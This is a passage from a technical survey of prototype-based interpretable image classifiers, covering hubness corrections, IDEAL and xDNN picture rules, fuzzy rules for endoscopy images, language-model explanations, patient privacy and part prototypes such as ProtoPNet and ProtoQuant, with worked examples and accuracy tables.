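Radovanović and colleagues found that hubs in real data lie mostly near the centres of clusters. K-means puts its prototypes there too, so a prototype classifier deliberately uses something like hubs. This works well as long as each hub attracts images of its own class. *Query-aware Hub Prototype Learning for Few-Shot 3D Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation* (2025) also builds prototypes from useful hubs, to label three-dimensional scans from a few examples. Earlier work mostly treated hubs as harmful, because a hub of one class can attract images of another.

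Comparing a new photograph with cluster centres can favour large clusters over small ones, even when the large cluster belongs to the wrong class. Suppose each photograph differs from the true average of its group by random variation with a squared length of 800. A new photograph is then √1,600, or 40, away from a centre of its own class that consists of one image. Averaging 100 photographs reduces the squared length of the random variation to 8. If those photographs belong to another class whose true average is 20 away from that of the first, their centre is √(400 + 800 + 8), or about 34.8, from the new photograph, and so closer than the centre of the correct class.

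Hubness alone doesn't make a classifier inaccurate. Radovanović and colleagues found almost no correlation across their 50 datasets between the skewness of the counts and the share of neighbours with the wrong label. That share depended mainly on how often points of different classes fell into the same cluster. Having many coordinates concentrates the wrong neighbours on a few "bad" hubs. When they gave these hubs less weight in the vote, accuracy improved on the six datasets they show. This is fairly good news for a prototype classifier, because a user could list the prototypes responsible for the most errors on labelled images and inspect those first.

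#### Correcting for hubs

Another remedy is to rescale the distances. Let μ(x) be the average distance from a point x to its nearest neighbours. The method that Salvy and colleagues favour replaces each distance with

d(x, y) · m / √(μ(x) · μ(y))

where m is the average of μ over all points, and repeats this several times. A hub has close neighbours, so its μ is small and its distances grow. Averaged over their datasets, this reduced the popularity of the top 1% from 8.8 times the average to 1.7 times, and the share of images that are never neighbours from 20% to almost zero. Scaling every feature vector to length 1, which amounts to comparing angles, helped much less. The figures after that were 6.0 and 12%.

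A classifier could apply this correction by storing one extra number per prototype and multiplying each distance by it. Salvy and colleagues developed their method for judging computer-generated images, so its benefit for IDEAL is untested. However, they cite earlier comparisons in which rescaling improved nearest-neighbour classification. The explanation would be a little harder to follow, because the winning prototype might no longer be the nearest one in the original space.

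### Prototypes with a spread of their own

A plain prototype is a single point, and a distance of 3 counts the same whether its class is tightly packed or widely scattered. A probabilistic prototype also stores a spread. The usual choice is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. For a single feature, its score is

(1 / (σ√(2π))) · e^(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²))

Suppose the bird prototype has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and the ship prototype has a mean of 6 and a spread of 3. A new image at 2.5 is closer to the bird mean, but it is 2.5 standard deviations from the bird and only about 1.2 from the ship, and the ship's score is almost four times as high. The classifier therefore returns "ship", and a user has to understand why it did not choose the nearer prototype.

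With many features, σ becomes a table of variances and covariances. For ViT-B's 768 coordinates, the table has 295,296 distinct numbers per prototype, far too many to estimate from a cluster of ten images. A frozen classifier would probably have to use a single spread per cluster, which it could compute from the cluster's members without training.

In their overview of prototype formulations, Li and colleagues compared several types of prototype on 200 bird species. With a DenseNet-121 backbone, Euclidean prototypes reached 33.6% accuracy, Gaussian ones 45.9% and prototypes compared by angle 68.7%. Their own type, HyperPG, which learns a preferred angle and a spread around it, reached 70.7%. An ordinary network scored 75.5%.

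These results are weak evidence about frozen features because they come from part-prototype networks trained together with their backbones. Li and colleagues found that Euclidean prototypes failed to learn at all with a vision transformer, and suggest that transformers place images near the surface of a sphere. However, IDEAL does well with Euclidean distance and a frozen transformer. The Euclidean score of 33.6% also looks too low to be a fair baseline, since ProtoPNet uses Euclidean prototypes and Rudin describes it as about as accurate as the networks it is based on.

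### Distance as a warning of error

If an image is far from every prototype, the classifier has nothing similar to compare it with, so its label might deserve less trust. Angelov and colleagues conclude that misclassified images tend to be farther from their closest prototype, and count this as a reason not to finetune, because distances in a frozen space can be compared across datasets. Their evidence is three pairs of examples:

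| Collection | Correctly labelled image | Nearest prototype | Misclassified image | Nearest prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | Abyssinian | 26.1 | Abyssinian labelled "Bengal" | 34.2 |
| STL-10 | Horse | 27.8 | Deer labelled "horse" | 37.0 |
| Caltech-101 | Camera | 22.5 | Chair labelled "Windsor chair" | 35.7 |

A cut-off at 30 would separate these six images perfectly. But the bird classifier, which uses the same frozen backbone, labelled the black-footed albatross correctly even though the image is 39.1 from its nearest prototype, farther than any of the three errors. That classifier had only 15 prototypes, and storing fewer usually leaves the nearest one farther away. Each collection and number of prototypes would therefore need its own cut-off, even in a shared feature space.

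Another possible warning sign is a small gap between the distance to the nearest prototype and the distance to the nearest prototype of another class. This check would flag the albatross, which was labelled correctly by a margin of 0.018, but would miss the deer, which was mislabelled as a horse. The deer's nearest prototype was a horse at 37.0, and the nearest from any other class was a dog at about 43.5. Voting among the three nearest prototypes would not have corrected any of the three errors, because in each case at least two of those prototypes belonged to the wrongly predicted class.

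Distance is probably more useful for detecting unusual images than for detecting errors. Radovanović and colleagues note that the distance to the kth nearest neighbour is a common measure of how much of an outlier a point is. But a classifier can confuse two similar cat breeds in an ordinary photograph that is close to prototypes of both.

One could easily test the claim by sorting the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images by distance to the nearest prototype and comparing the error rates of the closest and farthest tenths. Angelov and colleagues publish only selected cases, and Li and colleagues mention outlier detection with probabilistic prototypes as future work. Until someone sets a cut-off using labelled images from the task at hand, a large distance is a reason to check the label, though labels at small distances may also be wrong.

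## Explanations in images and in words

Angelov and colleagues show users the reason for a label as a row of pictures and as an IF-THEN rule. Both come directly from the distances to the stored examples, so explaining the classifier doesn't require a second model.

### Reading the picture display

The display shows the new image beside its three closest prototypes and its three most distant ones, each with its class and distance. The table gives the contents of two displays that Angelov and colleagues print for Abyssinian cats from Oxford-IIIT Pet. The classifier labelled the first cat correctly and the second as a Bengal. It used frozen ViT-B features and real images as prototypes, normally about ten for each of the 37 breeds.

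| Prototype | Abyssinian labelled "Abyssinian" | Abyssinian labelled "Bengal" |
|---|---|---|
| Closest | Abyssinian, 26.09 | Bengal, 34.24 |
| Second closest | Abyssinian, 27.17 | Maine Coon, 35.45 |
| Third closest | Egyptian Mau, 27.66 | Bengal, 35.99 |
| Third most distant | Keeshond, 56.98 | English Setter, 56.19 |
| Second most distant | Samoyed, 57.35 | Keeshond, 56.23 |
| Most distant | Keeshond, 57.66 | English Setter, 56.69 |

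In the first case, a user can look at the two Abyssinians and judge whether they resemble the new cat. The display also shows that the third-closest prototype is an Egyptian Mau, so deleting the two Abyssinian pictures would change the label to "Egyptian Mau". A heat map doesn't allow such an exact prediction.

In the second case, a user who knows the breeds can see that the cat doesn't look like the Bengal beside it and overrule the label. The Maine Coon in second place is another reason for doubt. But someone who has never seen an Abyssinian just sees a cat next to other cats and has little reason to object.

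As with the ship, the second display doesn't show how close the decision was. The nearest Abyssinian prototype could be at any distance from 35.99 upwards. If it was at 36.1, storing one more Abyssinian might fix the problem without any training. If it was at 45, the backbone probably represents this cat in a way that no small change to the prototypes will fix. The display could show how close the decision was by including the closest prototype from each of the three or four nearest breeds.

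The distant prototypes are much less useful. All six are dogs, and a Keeshond appears in both displays. They show that the feature space separates cats from dogs, which few users would doubt, and almost any cat would probably get similar ones. Near misses would be a better use of the space.

### Rules made of pictures

The same decision can be written as a rule. Angelov and Soares introduced this form for xDNN, and IDEAL keeps it:

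IF (query ~ picture 1) OR (query ~ picture 2) OR (query ~ picture 3) THEN "Abyssinian"

The sign ~ means "resembles", and "picture 1" and so on stand for the actual photographs in the rule. Each class has one such rule.

The rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. The degree of "query ~ picture" is the similarity score, and xDNN computes OR as the largest value. In the earlier two-number example, the Cauchy similarities were 0.67 and 0.50 for the two ships and 0.17 for the bird. The "ship" rule's condition is true to degree 0.67 and the "bird" rule's to degree 0.17, so the label is "ship". The rules always give the same label as winner-takes-all, so Rudin's objection to explanations that only approximate a model does not apply to them.

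However, a single rule can't be applied alone, because it doesn't define how similar two pictures must be to count as resembling each other. Every rule is true to some degree for every image. A complete version would be "IF the query resembles one of these pictures more than it resembles any picture in the other 36 rules, THEN Abyssinian", and a user would need all the rules to check it.

The rules also get long. In the preprint, Angelov and colleagues show three pictures each for the Abyssinian and the American Bulldog, but with ten prototypes per breed, each full rule would have ten pictures. For CIFAR-10, the full rule would have 500. On a collection of lung scans, xDNN's rule for COVID-19 contains 33 pictures and its rule for other patients contains 30.

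Angelov and Soares shorten the rules by merging prototypes. Each prototype has a "data cloud" made up of the points closer to it than to any other prototype, and neighbouring clouds of the same class merge into a "MegaCloud". For the road scenes, xDNN ended up with 27 MegaClouds for seven classes, which they compare with 521 prototypes for an earlier method of theirs. This comparison is a little unfair, since one MegaCloud can cover several prototypes and they don't report how many pictures xDNN stored. Merging doesn't change any label, because it only removes borders between regions of the same class. But it makes the rule harder to check, because no single picture represents a MegaCloud and the paper gives no formula for how similar an image is to one.

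#### Similar in what respect?

The more basic limitation is that the rule's conditions are pictures, and the rule doesn't specify which properties make an image similar to them. An Abyssinian may resemble picture 1 in its coat, its ears, its pose or the carpet it is sitting on, and the rule is the same in each case. *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) calls this the ambiguity of prototypes.

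People will usually interpret "resembles" by their own idea of similarity, which may differ from the backbone's. In *Relational Visual Similarity*, Nguyen, Mo and colleagues (2025) compare a reference picture with two groups of images, one that shares its colours, shapes or type of object, and one that shares only a relation, such as something changing over time. They expect people to call both groups similar to the reference, while common similarity models rate only the first as similar. A user who reads "resembles" in the broader sense would misunderstand what the classifier had computed.

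### What is lost when the prototype is an average

The rules are exact only if they show the same examples that the classifier compares with the query. K-means centres give higher accuracy, but the true rule then becomes "IF the query resembles the average of these pictures", and nobody can look at that average. Angelov and colleagues accept that the centres are not interpretable on their own, but point out that one can still attribute the decision to the members of the cluster.

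This attribution is looser than it sounds. For a cluster with centre μ and members x₁ to xₙ, the average squared distance from a new image x to the members is

|x − μ|² + V

where V is the average squared distance of the members from their own centre. The classifier uses only the first term. If a cluster is widely spread, V is large, and the new image can be close to the centre but far from every member.

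Suppose a ship cluster has two members, at (1, 0) and (1, 10), so its centre is at (1, 5). A bird prototype is at (4, 5), and the new image is at (2, 5). The ship centre is 1 away and the bird prototype is 2 away, so the label is "ship". But each ship in the cluster is about 5.1 away. A user shown those two ships as the explanation, alongside the bird, would reasonably ask why the classifier hadn't chosen "bird". KMEx has this problem with the one training image it displays, and showing the whole cluster doesn't solve it.

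With 5,000 centres on CIFAR-10, the average cluster has ten members, which fit on a screen. With 120 centres it has about 417, so someone has to choose which ones to show, and the choice affects how convincing the explanation looks. No single member is the reason for the label, because removing one of the 417 would move the centre only slightly. Removing a real image that serves as a prototype, however, can change a label by itself, as with the Abyssinian.

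### Low, Medium and High: rules for endoscopy images

In *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis add words for the degree of similarity. They use frozen features to find abnormal tissue in pictures from inside the digestive tract. The features come from ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer trained without labels on either ImageNet or GastroNet-5M, a large collection of endoscopy images.

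#### From patches to prototypes

The backbone divides each picture into 196 patches and represents each patch as 384 numbers. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis cluster the patches of each class separately and keep between 5 and 15 prototypes per class. The paper describes the clustering method as k-medoids in one place and k-means in another, but users see the nearest real patch either way.

Two of the three collections have labels only for whole images, so every patch in an abnormal image counts as abnormal, even if it shows healthy tissue. An "abnormal" prototype may therefore show healthy tissue. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis warn that this can bias the abnormal prototypes towards the general look of an image and away from the lesion. The third collection, Kvasir-SEG, avoids the problem because it has outlines of each polyp.

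#### From similarities to words

The similarity between a patch f and a prototype p is

s = 1 − |f − p| / (sum of the distances from f to all prototypes)

The similarity to a prototype is 1 minus that prototype's share of the summed distances, which IDEAL can also report. With 30 prototypes, the average similarity would be 0.97, so all the scores would look high. To avoid this, the method rescales the scores for each prototype so that the lowest similarity among the training patches becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

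Next, one-dimensional k-means sorts each prototype's training similarities into three groups, called Low, Medium and High. Suppose the group centres are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A triangular membership function gives a similarity of 0.5 full membership in Medium, and this membership falls linearly to zero at 0.2 and 0.8. A similarity of 0.7 is one third Medium and two thirds High. The method keeps only the term with the larger membership, so it describes a patch with this similarity as "High".

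To classify the patch, the method multiplies each similarity by the membership of its stronger term and averages the results for each class. Suppose the patch has a similarity of 0.7 to the only abnormal prototype and 0.3 to the only normal one. The evidence for "abnormal" is 0.7 × 0.67, or 0.47. The similarity of 0.3 is two thirds Low, so the evidence for "normal" is 0.3 × 0.67, or 0.20. The method labels the patch abnormal with a "relative certainty" of 0.27, the difference between the two. It labels a whole picture abnormal if at least half of its patches are.

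Multiplying by the membership can lower the evidence for "abnormal" as a patch becomes more similar to abnormal tissue, which readers are unlikely to guess from the words. With these triangles, a patch with a similarity of 0.5 to the abnormal prototype is fully Medium and contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.50. At a similarity of 0.6, it is only two thirds Medium and contributes 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.40.

#### The rules and what they leave out

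A rule lists the strongest conditions for each class. In one example from Kvasir-SEG, a patch is High for an abnormal prototype and Low for a normal one, which gives a relative certainty of 0.47 that it is abnormal. To build the rule set, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis record the pattern of terms for every training patch and delete the duplicates. On KID, a collection of pictures from swallowed capsule cameras, this left 35 rules with at most six conditions each. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis set that limit because people can supposedly keep seven items in mind, give or take two.

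They also report that scoring the rules reproduces the classifier's decisions exactly. The decisions match because the scoring uses the same numerical evidence, so a reader who has only the words can't always repeat it. If a patch is High for both a normal and an abnormal prototype, a reader needs the numbers to choose the class. The evidence also comes from all the prototypes, of which there may be 30, while the rule mentions at most six conditions. Going from 5 to 15 prototypes per class raised the score on KID from 0.778 to 0.847 without lengthening the rules, but it also increased the number of comparisons they omit. IDEAL's rules leave nothing out but can be hundreds of pictures long.

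The words are also relative. "High" means high for that prototype among the training patches, so the same distance may be High for one prototype and Medium for another. The words describe only how similar two patches are, so a doctor who reads "Abnormal: High" has to look at the patch to find out whether the similarity lies in the colour, the blood vessels or a reflection from the camera's light.

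#### Accuracy and the effect of medical pretraining

The table compares the fuzzy rules with three other classifiers that use the same frozen features from the backbone's last block. A support vector machine (SVM) can draw a curved boundary between classes. The scores for KID and Kvasir-v2 are AUROC for telling normal from abnormal pictures. The scores for Kvasir-SEG are Dice scores, calculated as twice the overlap between the predicted and true polyp areas, divided by the sum of the two areas.

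| Classifier | KID, ImageNet | KID, GastroNet | Kvasir-v2, ImageNet | Kvasir-v2, GastroNet | Kvasir-SEG, ImageNet | Kvasir-SEG, GastroNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| SVM | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

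Vasilakakis and Iakovidis conclude that interpretability does not significantly reduce accuracy. With GastroNet features, this is true on Kvasir-v2 and nearly true elsewhere, where the rules score 0.03 below the best classifier. With ImageNet features, they score 0.06 to 0.08 below it. For polyps alone on KID, the gap reaches 0.07 even with GastroNet features. The rules do better than nearest neighbours in every column, but only by 0.01 on KID.

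Pretraining on endoscopy images helps the similarity-based methods most. On KID, it raises the scores of the fuzzy rules and nearest neighbours by 0.03 each but doesn't improve the linear probe or the SVM. On Kvasir-v2, nearest neighbours gain 0.14 and the SVM gains nothing. This is probably because a plain distance has no way to down-weight useless coordinates, as in the earlier X-ray example. A backbone trained on the right kind of picture may therefore be an alternative to finetuning for users who want prototypes on medical images. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis also write that fewer and shorter rules are needed with such a backbone, but they report the number of rules only for GastroNet features, so it can't be compared with the number for other features.

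#### Checking artificial images

The rules can also be used to check computer-generated medical images. On average, the classifier classified 124 of the 196 patches in real polyp pictures from KID as abnormal, but only 85 in polyp pictures generated by a program called StyleGAN. One abnormal prototype was the closest match for 10% of the patches in real polyps and for none in StyleGAN's, so the program apparently never produces that kind of tissue. The usual quality scores are single numbers and wouldn't have shown what was missing. StyleGAN's ulcer pictures matched the real ones much more closely.

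This is perhaps the best evidence that the rules are informative, although there were only 44 real polyp pictures. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis leave tests with clinicians to future work, so it is unknown whether the rules help doctors.

### Descriptions from language models

Explaining how two pictures are alike means naming what they share. A vision-language model, which writes text about the pictures it is given, could do this automatically. *Tell me why* (2025), which builds prototype classifiers on large pretrained vision models, presents textual descriptions as the natural next step.

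The simplest way is to give such a model the new cat and its closest prototype and prompt it to list what they have in common. The output might be that both have large ears and a reddish coat. This could be true but unrelated to the decision, because the language model has no access to the backbone's features. The backbone may have placed the two cats close together because of the carpet. The language model would probably list shared traits just as easily for the cat that was mistaken for a Bengal, which would make the wrong label more convincing.

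*Believing without Seeing* (2025) describes this danger for explanations that vision-language models give of their own answers. These explanations can mislead people when the answer is wrong, and people are especially likely to rely on them too much when they can't see the picture. The paper proposes scoring explanations for visual fidelity (how well they match the picture) and contrastiveness (roughly, whether they separate the answer from plausible alternatives). "Large ears" could score well on fidelity for the misclassified cat but would score poorly on contrastiveness, because it fits several breeds. Neither score measures whether a separate classifier used the ears.

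#### Words added after the decision

Sammani and Deligiannis made a more general criticism in 2025. Most systems that explain an image classifier in sentences train a separate text generator on explanations written by people, so the output reflects what those people wanted to read rather than how the classifier reached its decision. Their own method needs no such examples and uses a small network to relate the classifier's internal representation of each class to the class's name. *Zero Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision Critical Features* (2026) instead translates the features that were critical to a decision into text. Both methods still add the words afterwards, but they start from the classifier's own features, so the words are more likely to be right. Sammani and Deligiannis's method would need adapting for IDEAL, because IDEAL has many prototypes per class and no trained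 last layer.

*A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to describe a classifier's behaviour over a whole dataset as well as on single images, partly to find where it fails. This seems a safer use, because a developer can test a suggested failure, such as misclassifying cats on carpets, on more pictures, whereas a user with a single label usually can't.

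#### Words and prototypes together

The classifier in *Interpretable Object Recognition by Semantic Prototype Analysis* (2024) compares parts of an image with learned part prototypes, and a finetuned vision-language model then gives each prototype a tag, such as "pointed ear". The tags make the explanation easier to read, but the predicted class depends only on the similarities. Changing "pointed ear" to "round ear" would make the explanation false without changing any prediction.

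*PRISM* (2026) gives language more influence by using it to guide the training of the prototypes, so that they come closer to concepts people can name. Words therefore affect the prototypes and, through them, the classifier's labels, but a particular match may still be due to something other than the named property.

Words are fully part of the decision only in a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named properties and then computes the label from them. If a user corrects "spotted coat" to "plain coat", the label can change. According to *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026), such models often have to be retrained or built in a particular way, which makes them awkward to use with an existing backbone.

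The FLUENT system explains its classifications in words that come from experts. One of its rules for bees is that a green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs. FLUENT trains one classifier for the species and one for each property, all on features from a pretrained backbone, and measures how often each is wrong. It then looks for the rule that best fits all their predictions, giving less weight to the less reliable classifiers. For each property the rule requires, it highlights a patch of the new image. For each property that must be absent, it finds a similar image that has the property, so that a beginner can see what a fuzzy body, for example, looks like.

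FLUENT's rule is much closer than IDEAL's rules to what an expert would say. But the species classifier doesn't use the rule, and Mirhaji and colleagues say that the rule does not reconstruct how the classifier decided. The rule can be for a different species from the one the classifier predicts, so they measure the accuracy of the two separately.

#### Testing the words against the distance

A proposed description is fairly easy to check with a frozen prototype classifier. *This Looks Like That, Because …* runs a similar check for part prototypes by altering an image's hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture and measuring how much its similarity to the prototype changes.

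For the Abyssinian, one could convert the photograph to grey and run it through the backbone again. If its distance to the closest prototype rose from 26.1 to 33, colour was probably important to the match. If it rose only to 26.5, colour mattered little, and a sentence about a "reddish coat" would be a poor explanation. The same test works for the carpet if an image editor can replace it. Each test takes one pass through the backbone and no training. The distance may also change for reasons unrelated to the property, because the altered picture may be unlike those the backbone was trained on. Still, the test checks the words against the distance that decided the label, which a language model's description alone does not do.

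### Patients in the pictures

An explanation by example shows users part of the training data. This hardly matters for pictures of cats and ships, but the two rules xDNN uses to explain a COVID-19 diagnosis display 63 real lung scans. Although those scans were already public, a hospital that trained the same classifier on its own patients' scans would show those scans to every user. In the journal version, Angelov and colleagues warn that exposing prototypes in medical applications "may be unethical or illegal".

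Removing names from the pictures may not be enough, because a rare condition or an unusual implant can identify a patient. Showing only a few prototypes at a time doesn't help much either, because someone who submits many different images will see different neighbours each time and could eventually collect most of the store.

Several of the methods above reduce the risk but weaken the explanation. A classifier that stores only cluster centres has no pictures to show, though a centre with a single member is still one patient's feature vector. The endoscopy rules show patches that cover about half a percent of a picture, which are much harder to trace to a person but harder to interpret. A hospital could display similar scans from volunteers in place of the real prototypes, but then users would not see the images that determined the label.

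Storing real images as prototypes helps protect privacy. If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital can delete that patient's prototype and keep using the classifier immediately, because the frozen backbone never trained on the scan. If the prototypes were k-means centres, the hospital would have to recompute the centre that included the scan. If the backbone had been finetuned on the scan, the hospital might have to repeat the training.

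## Prototypes for parts of an image

A part prototype represents one region of an image, such as a beak or a wing, so a user can see which region of a new image matched which region of an old one. Comparing whole images doesn't show which parts made them similar.

### How ProtoPNet compares patches

Most part-prototype methods descend from ProtoPNet, by Chen and colleagues, which trains its backbone and its prototypes together. The backbone, a convolutional network, turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 vectors, one per patch, and each prototype is a single vector of the same length. For CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all. It classifies a bird as follows:

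1. It measures the distance d from every prototype to each of the 49 patches.
2. It converts each distance into a similarity score.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the score of the best-matching patch.
4. For each species, it multiplies the 2,000 scores by that species' weights and adds them up.

The similarity score is

s = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

where the tiny constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. In one example, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Ignoring ε, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. Near zero the score rises steeply, and halving a small distance adds about 1.4 points.

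A species' weights start at 1 for its own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. The last stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that a species' score comes mainly from the bird's resemblance to that species' prototypes. For a red-bellied woodpecker, the best matches for one head prototype and one wing prototype score 6.499 and 4.392, and both count towards the species' total.

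Chen and colleagues prove that replacing the prototypes with real patches, which happens before that last stage, can't change a correct prediction if the prototypes move little enough and the winning class leads by at least 2m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)). Here m is the number of prototypes per class, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets the limits on the movement. With ten prototypes per class, the required lead is at least 13.9 points for any δ, so the guarantee covers only very clear cases.

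The whole method loses little accuracy. On pictures cropped to the bird, ProtoPNet scored 1.5 and 2.9 points higher than the ordinary network with two VGG backbones, and 0.3 to 3.5 points lower with four newer ones. But all these backbones had been trained on the bird pictures.

### Patch vectors from a pretrained transformer

Without any training on the new task, a vision transformer provides a vector for each patch of an image and one for the whole image. A classifier can cluster the patch vectors much as IDEAL clusters whole images, and the endoscopy rules already work this way.

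In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) build part prototypes for the bird dataset CUB from DINOv2 features. They separate the bird from the background, divide each species' bird patches into five groups of roughly equal size, and use the average of each group as a prototype. As in ProtoPNet, only the best-matching patch counts for each prototype, but they compare patches with prototypes by cosine similarity instead of distance.

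With the backbone frozen, this method reached 77.96% accuracy. Zhu and colleagues then inserted one new transformer block, which at first passes the features on unchanged, and trained it while keeping the prototypes and the original weights fixed. Accuracy rose to 91.02%. Training this block changes the features, so the final classifier does not use a frozen feature space.

About ten points of the 13-point gap seem to come from deciding with five part averages per species, so freezing is probably not the main cause. *DINO-QPM* (2026), which builds another interpretable classifier on DINOv2, reports that a linear probe on the frozen overall vector scores 87.9% on the same birds, though the set-ups differ.

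These prototypes also remain averages, because the method never moves them onto real patches. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a limitation. Users instead see the training patches closest to each prototype, as with KMEx.

### ProtoQuant: one list of parts for all classes

ProtoQuant replaces the separate prototypes of each class with a codebook, a list of vectors called codes that all classes share. For example, a code for a dark wing can support every bird species that has one. ProtoQuant learns the codebook from patch vectors without labels. It assigns each patch to the code with the highest cosine similarity and moves that code slightly towards the patch, much like k-means done in small steps over all classes at once. *ProtoQuant* recommends about ten codes per class, though one of its bird classifiers has 3,000 codes for 200 species.

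To classify an image, ProtoQuant divides each patch among the codes. The share of patch z that goes to code c is

exp(cos(z, c)/α) / (the sum of exp(cos(z, c′)/α) over all codes c′)

When α is 0.1, a code with a cosine of 0.9 gets 7.4 times the share of one with 0.7. The paper's formula multiplies by α instead of dividing, which must be a mistake. Multiplying would give a code pointing in exactly the patch's direction only 1.22 times the share of one pointing the opposite way, and according to the paper's appendix, smaller values of α make the competition sharper.

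Each code's score is its largest share in any patch. A layer of non-negative weights adds up the scores for each class, so no code can count against a class. The explanation shows the codes that contributed most, where they matched in the new image, and the training patches closest to them. The table compares the percentage accuracy with that of an ordinary classifier on the same backbone.

| Images | Backbone | Ordinary classifier | ProtoQuant |
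|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | ResNet-50 | 84.5 | 82.5 |
| CUB birds | ConvNeXt-Tiny (convolutional) | 88.4 | 87.6 |
| CUB birds | DeiT-Small (transformer) | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 80.85 | 77.86 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-Large | 84.14 | 82.87 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 80.70 | 80.13 |

These are good results, but "frozen" has a weaker meaning here than in IDEAL. *DisParQ* (2026), which uses ProtoQuant as a baseline, notes that ProtoQuant trains its backbone on the target dataset before freezing it. The small losses in the table therefore come from replacing the last layer of a classifier already trained on that dataset, much as with prototypes in IDEAL's finetuned spaces.

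*DisParQ* also measures how finetuning the backbone affects the parts. It tests ProtoQuant on PartImageNet, a dataset with outlined object parts, using DINOv2 both as pretrained and after finetuning. Finetuning raised the accuracy of a linear probe from 85.2% to 89.1%, but lowered the average overlap between ProtoQuant's parts and the outlined ones from 33.7% to 9.3%. Training only to tell classes apart doesn't require the backbone to keep a dog's ear distinct from its paw, since both are evidence for "dog". For part prototypes, this is a stronger reason to freeze the backbone than the time saved.

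#### How many parts decide

A user who sees only a few codes may also underestimate how many matter. On the birds, ProtoQuant reached 87.76% accuracy with all 3,000 codes. Accuracy fell to 67.21% when only the ten codes with the highest weights counted for each species, and to 31.26% with one code per species. Further training of the remaining codes raised the ten-code version to 86.07%, so short explanations are possible, but the classifier has to be trained to work with few codes.

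A code also does not always stand for one part. Its closest patches might include wings, heads and a branch, which makes the code hard to name. In the paper's test, an average of 47% of the ten patches most similar to a code show the same labelled body part, about the same as for ProtoPNet.

### Sets of parts for telling gazelles apart

*Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* uses a frozen, pretrained DINOv3 transformer to tell males from females in camera-trap photos. Males have long, ringed horns and heavier necks, but in many photos the horns are blurred or partly hidden. Each prototype is therefore a set of 4 to 12 patch vectors, which may represent two separate horns or a neck and chest.

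The method finds its prototypes in four steps:

1. In each training picture, it keeps the 30% of patches that contribute most to the backbone's overall vector, which are mostly on the animal.
2. It groups them with k-means, discards groups of fewer than four patches and trims large ones to 12.
3. It averages each group and sorts the averages from all pictures into 96 clusters.
4. From each cluster, it takes the real group closest to the centre as a prototype.

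At this point every prototype is the feature vector of a patch from a training picture of a gazelle. Training then adjusts the vectors in each set and the class weights, so the final prototypes no longer match any patch exactly. To show what a prototype stands for after training, the method finds the training pictures that match it best.

#### Matching a whole set

If each vector in a set simply took its best patch, both horn vectors might choose the same, clearer horn and count it twice. The method makes them compete by reducing a patch's value to each vector when several claim it. A gazelle in profile may show only one horn, so a vector can also decline to match. Its influence is multiplied by

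g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − a)/0.1))

where s is its highest cosine with any patch and a is a learned threshold that starts at 0.2. A vector whose best match is 0.5 keeps 95% of its influence, and one whose best match is 0 keeps 12%. The prototype's score is the average over all its vectors, including those that declined, so a missing horn lowers the score. As in ProtoQuant, weights that can't be negative add the scores up for each class.

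#### Accuracy on new cameras

The dataset has 1,833 pictures, including 1,109 for training and 240 for testing. The test pictures come from eight cameras that took none of the training pictures, because a classifier could otherwise infer the sex from vegetation and camera position. But summer and winter campaigns at the same place count as different sites, so some test backgrounds may have appeared in training.

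The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.878, averaged over the two sexes, compared with 0.891 for a linear probe on the same frozen features. The difference in accuracy is about three pictures. Prototypes with only one vector scored 0.838, which supports using sets of vectors. The best earlier classifier for this dataset, an ordinary network, scored 0.758, so most of the improvement comes from DINOv3 rather than the prototypes.

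The prototypes with the most influence covered horns, necks and bodies, while the three with the least influence showed habitat. Removing those three and briefly retraining gave a score of 0.874, from which the paper concludes that the classifier relies on anatomy. However, this assumes that a horn patch contains information only about the horn. An ecologist can remove prototypes this way without any knowledge of neural networks, whereas a linear probe has no prototypes to remove.

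The four methods differ in what they store and in how far they leave the backbone alone:

| Method | A prototype is | Backbone |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | One real patch | Trained with the prototypes |
| Zhu and colleagues | The average of a group of patches | Original weights fixed, one added block trained |
| ProtoQuant | A code shared by all classes | Trained on the task, then frozen |
| Part sets for gazelles | 4 to 12 vectors that began as real patches | Frozen as pretrained |

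### Evidence from outside the highlighted region

Each block of a transformer replaces a patch's vector with a mixture of that vector and those of the other patches. Suppose one coordinate measures how grassy a patch is, starting at 0 for a horn and 1 for the grass around it. If each block takes 70% from the patch itself and 30% from its surroundings, the horn patch has a value of 0.3 after one block and 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.51 after two. If males in the training pictures stand in grass more often than females, a "horn" prototype can respond partly to grass, while the heat map still marks the horn.

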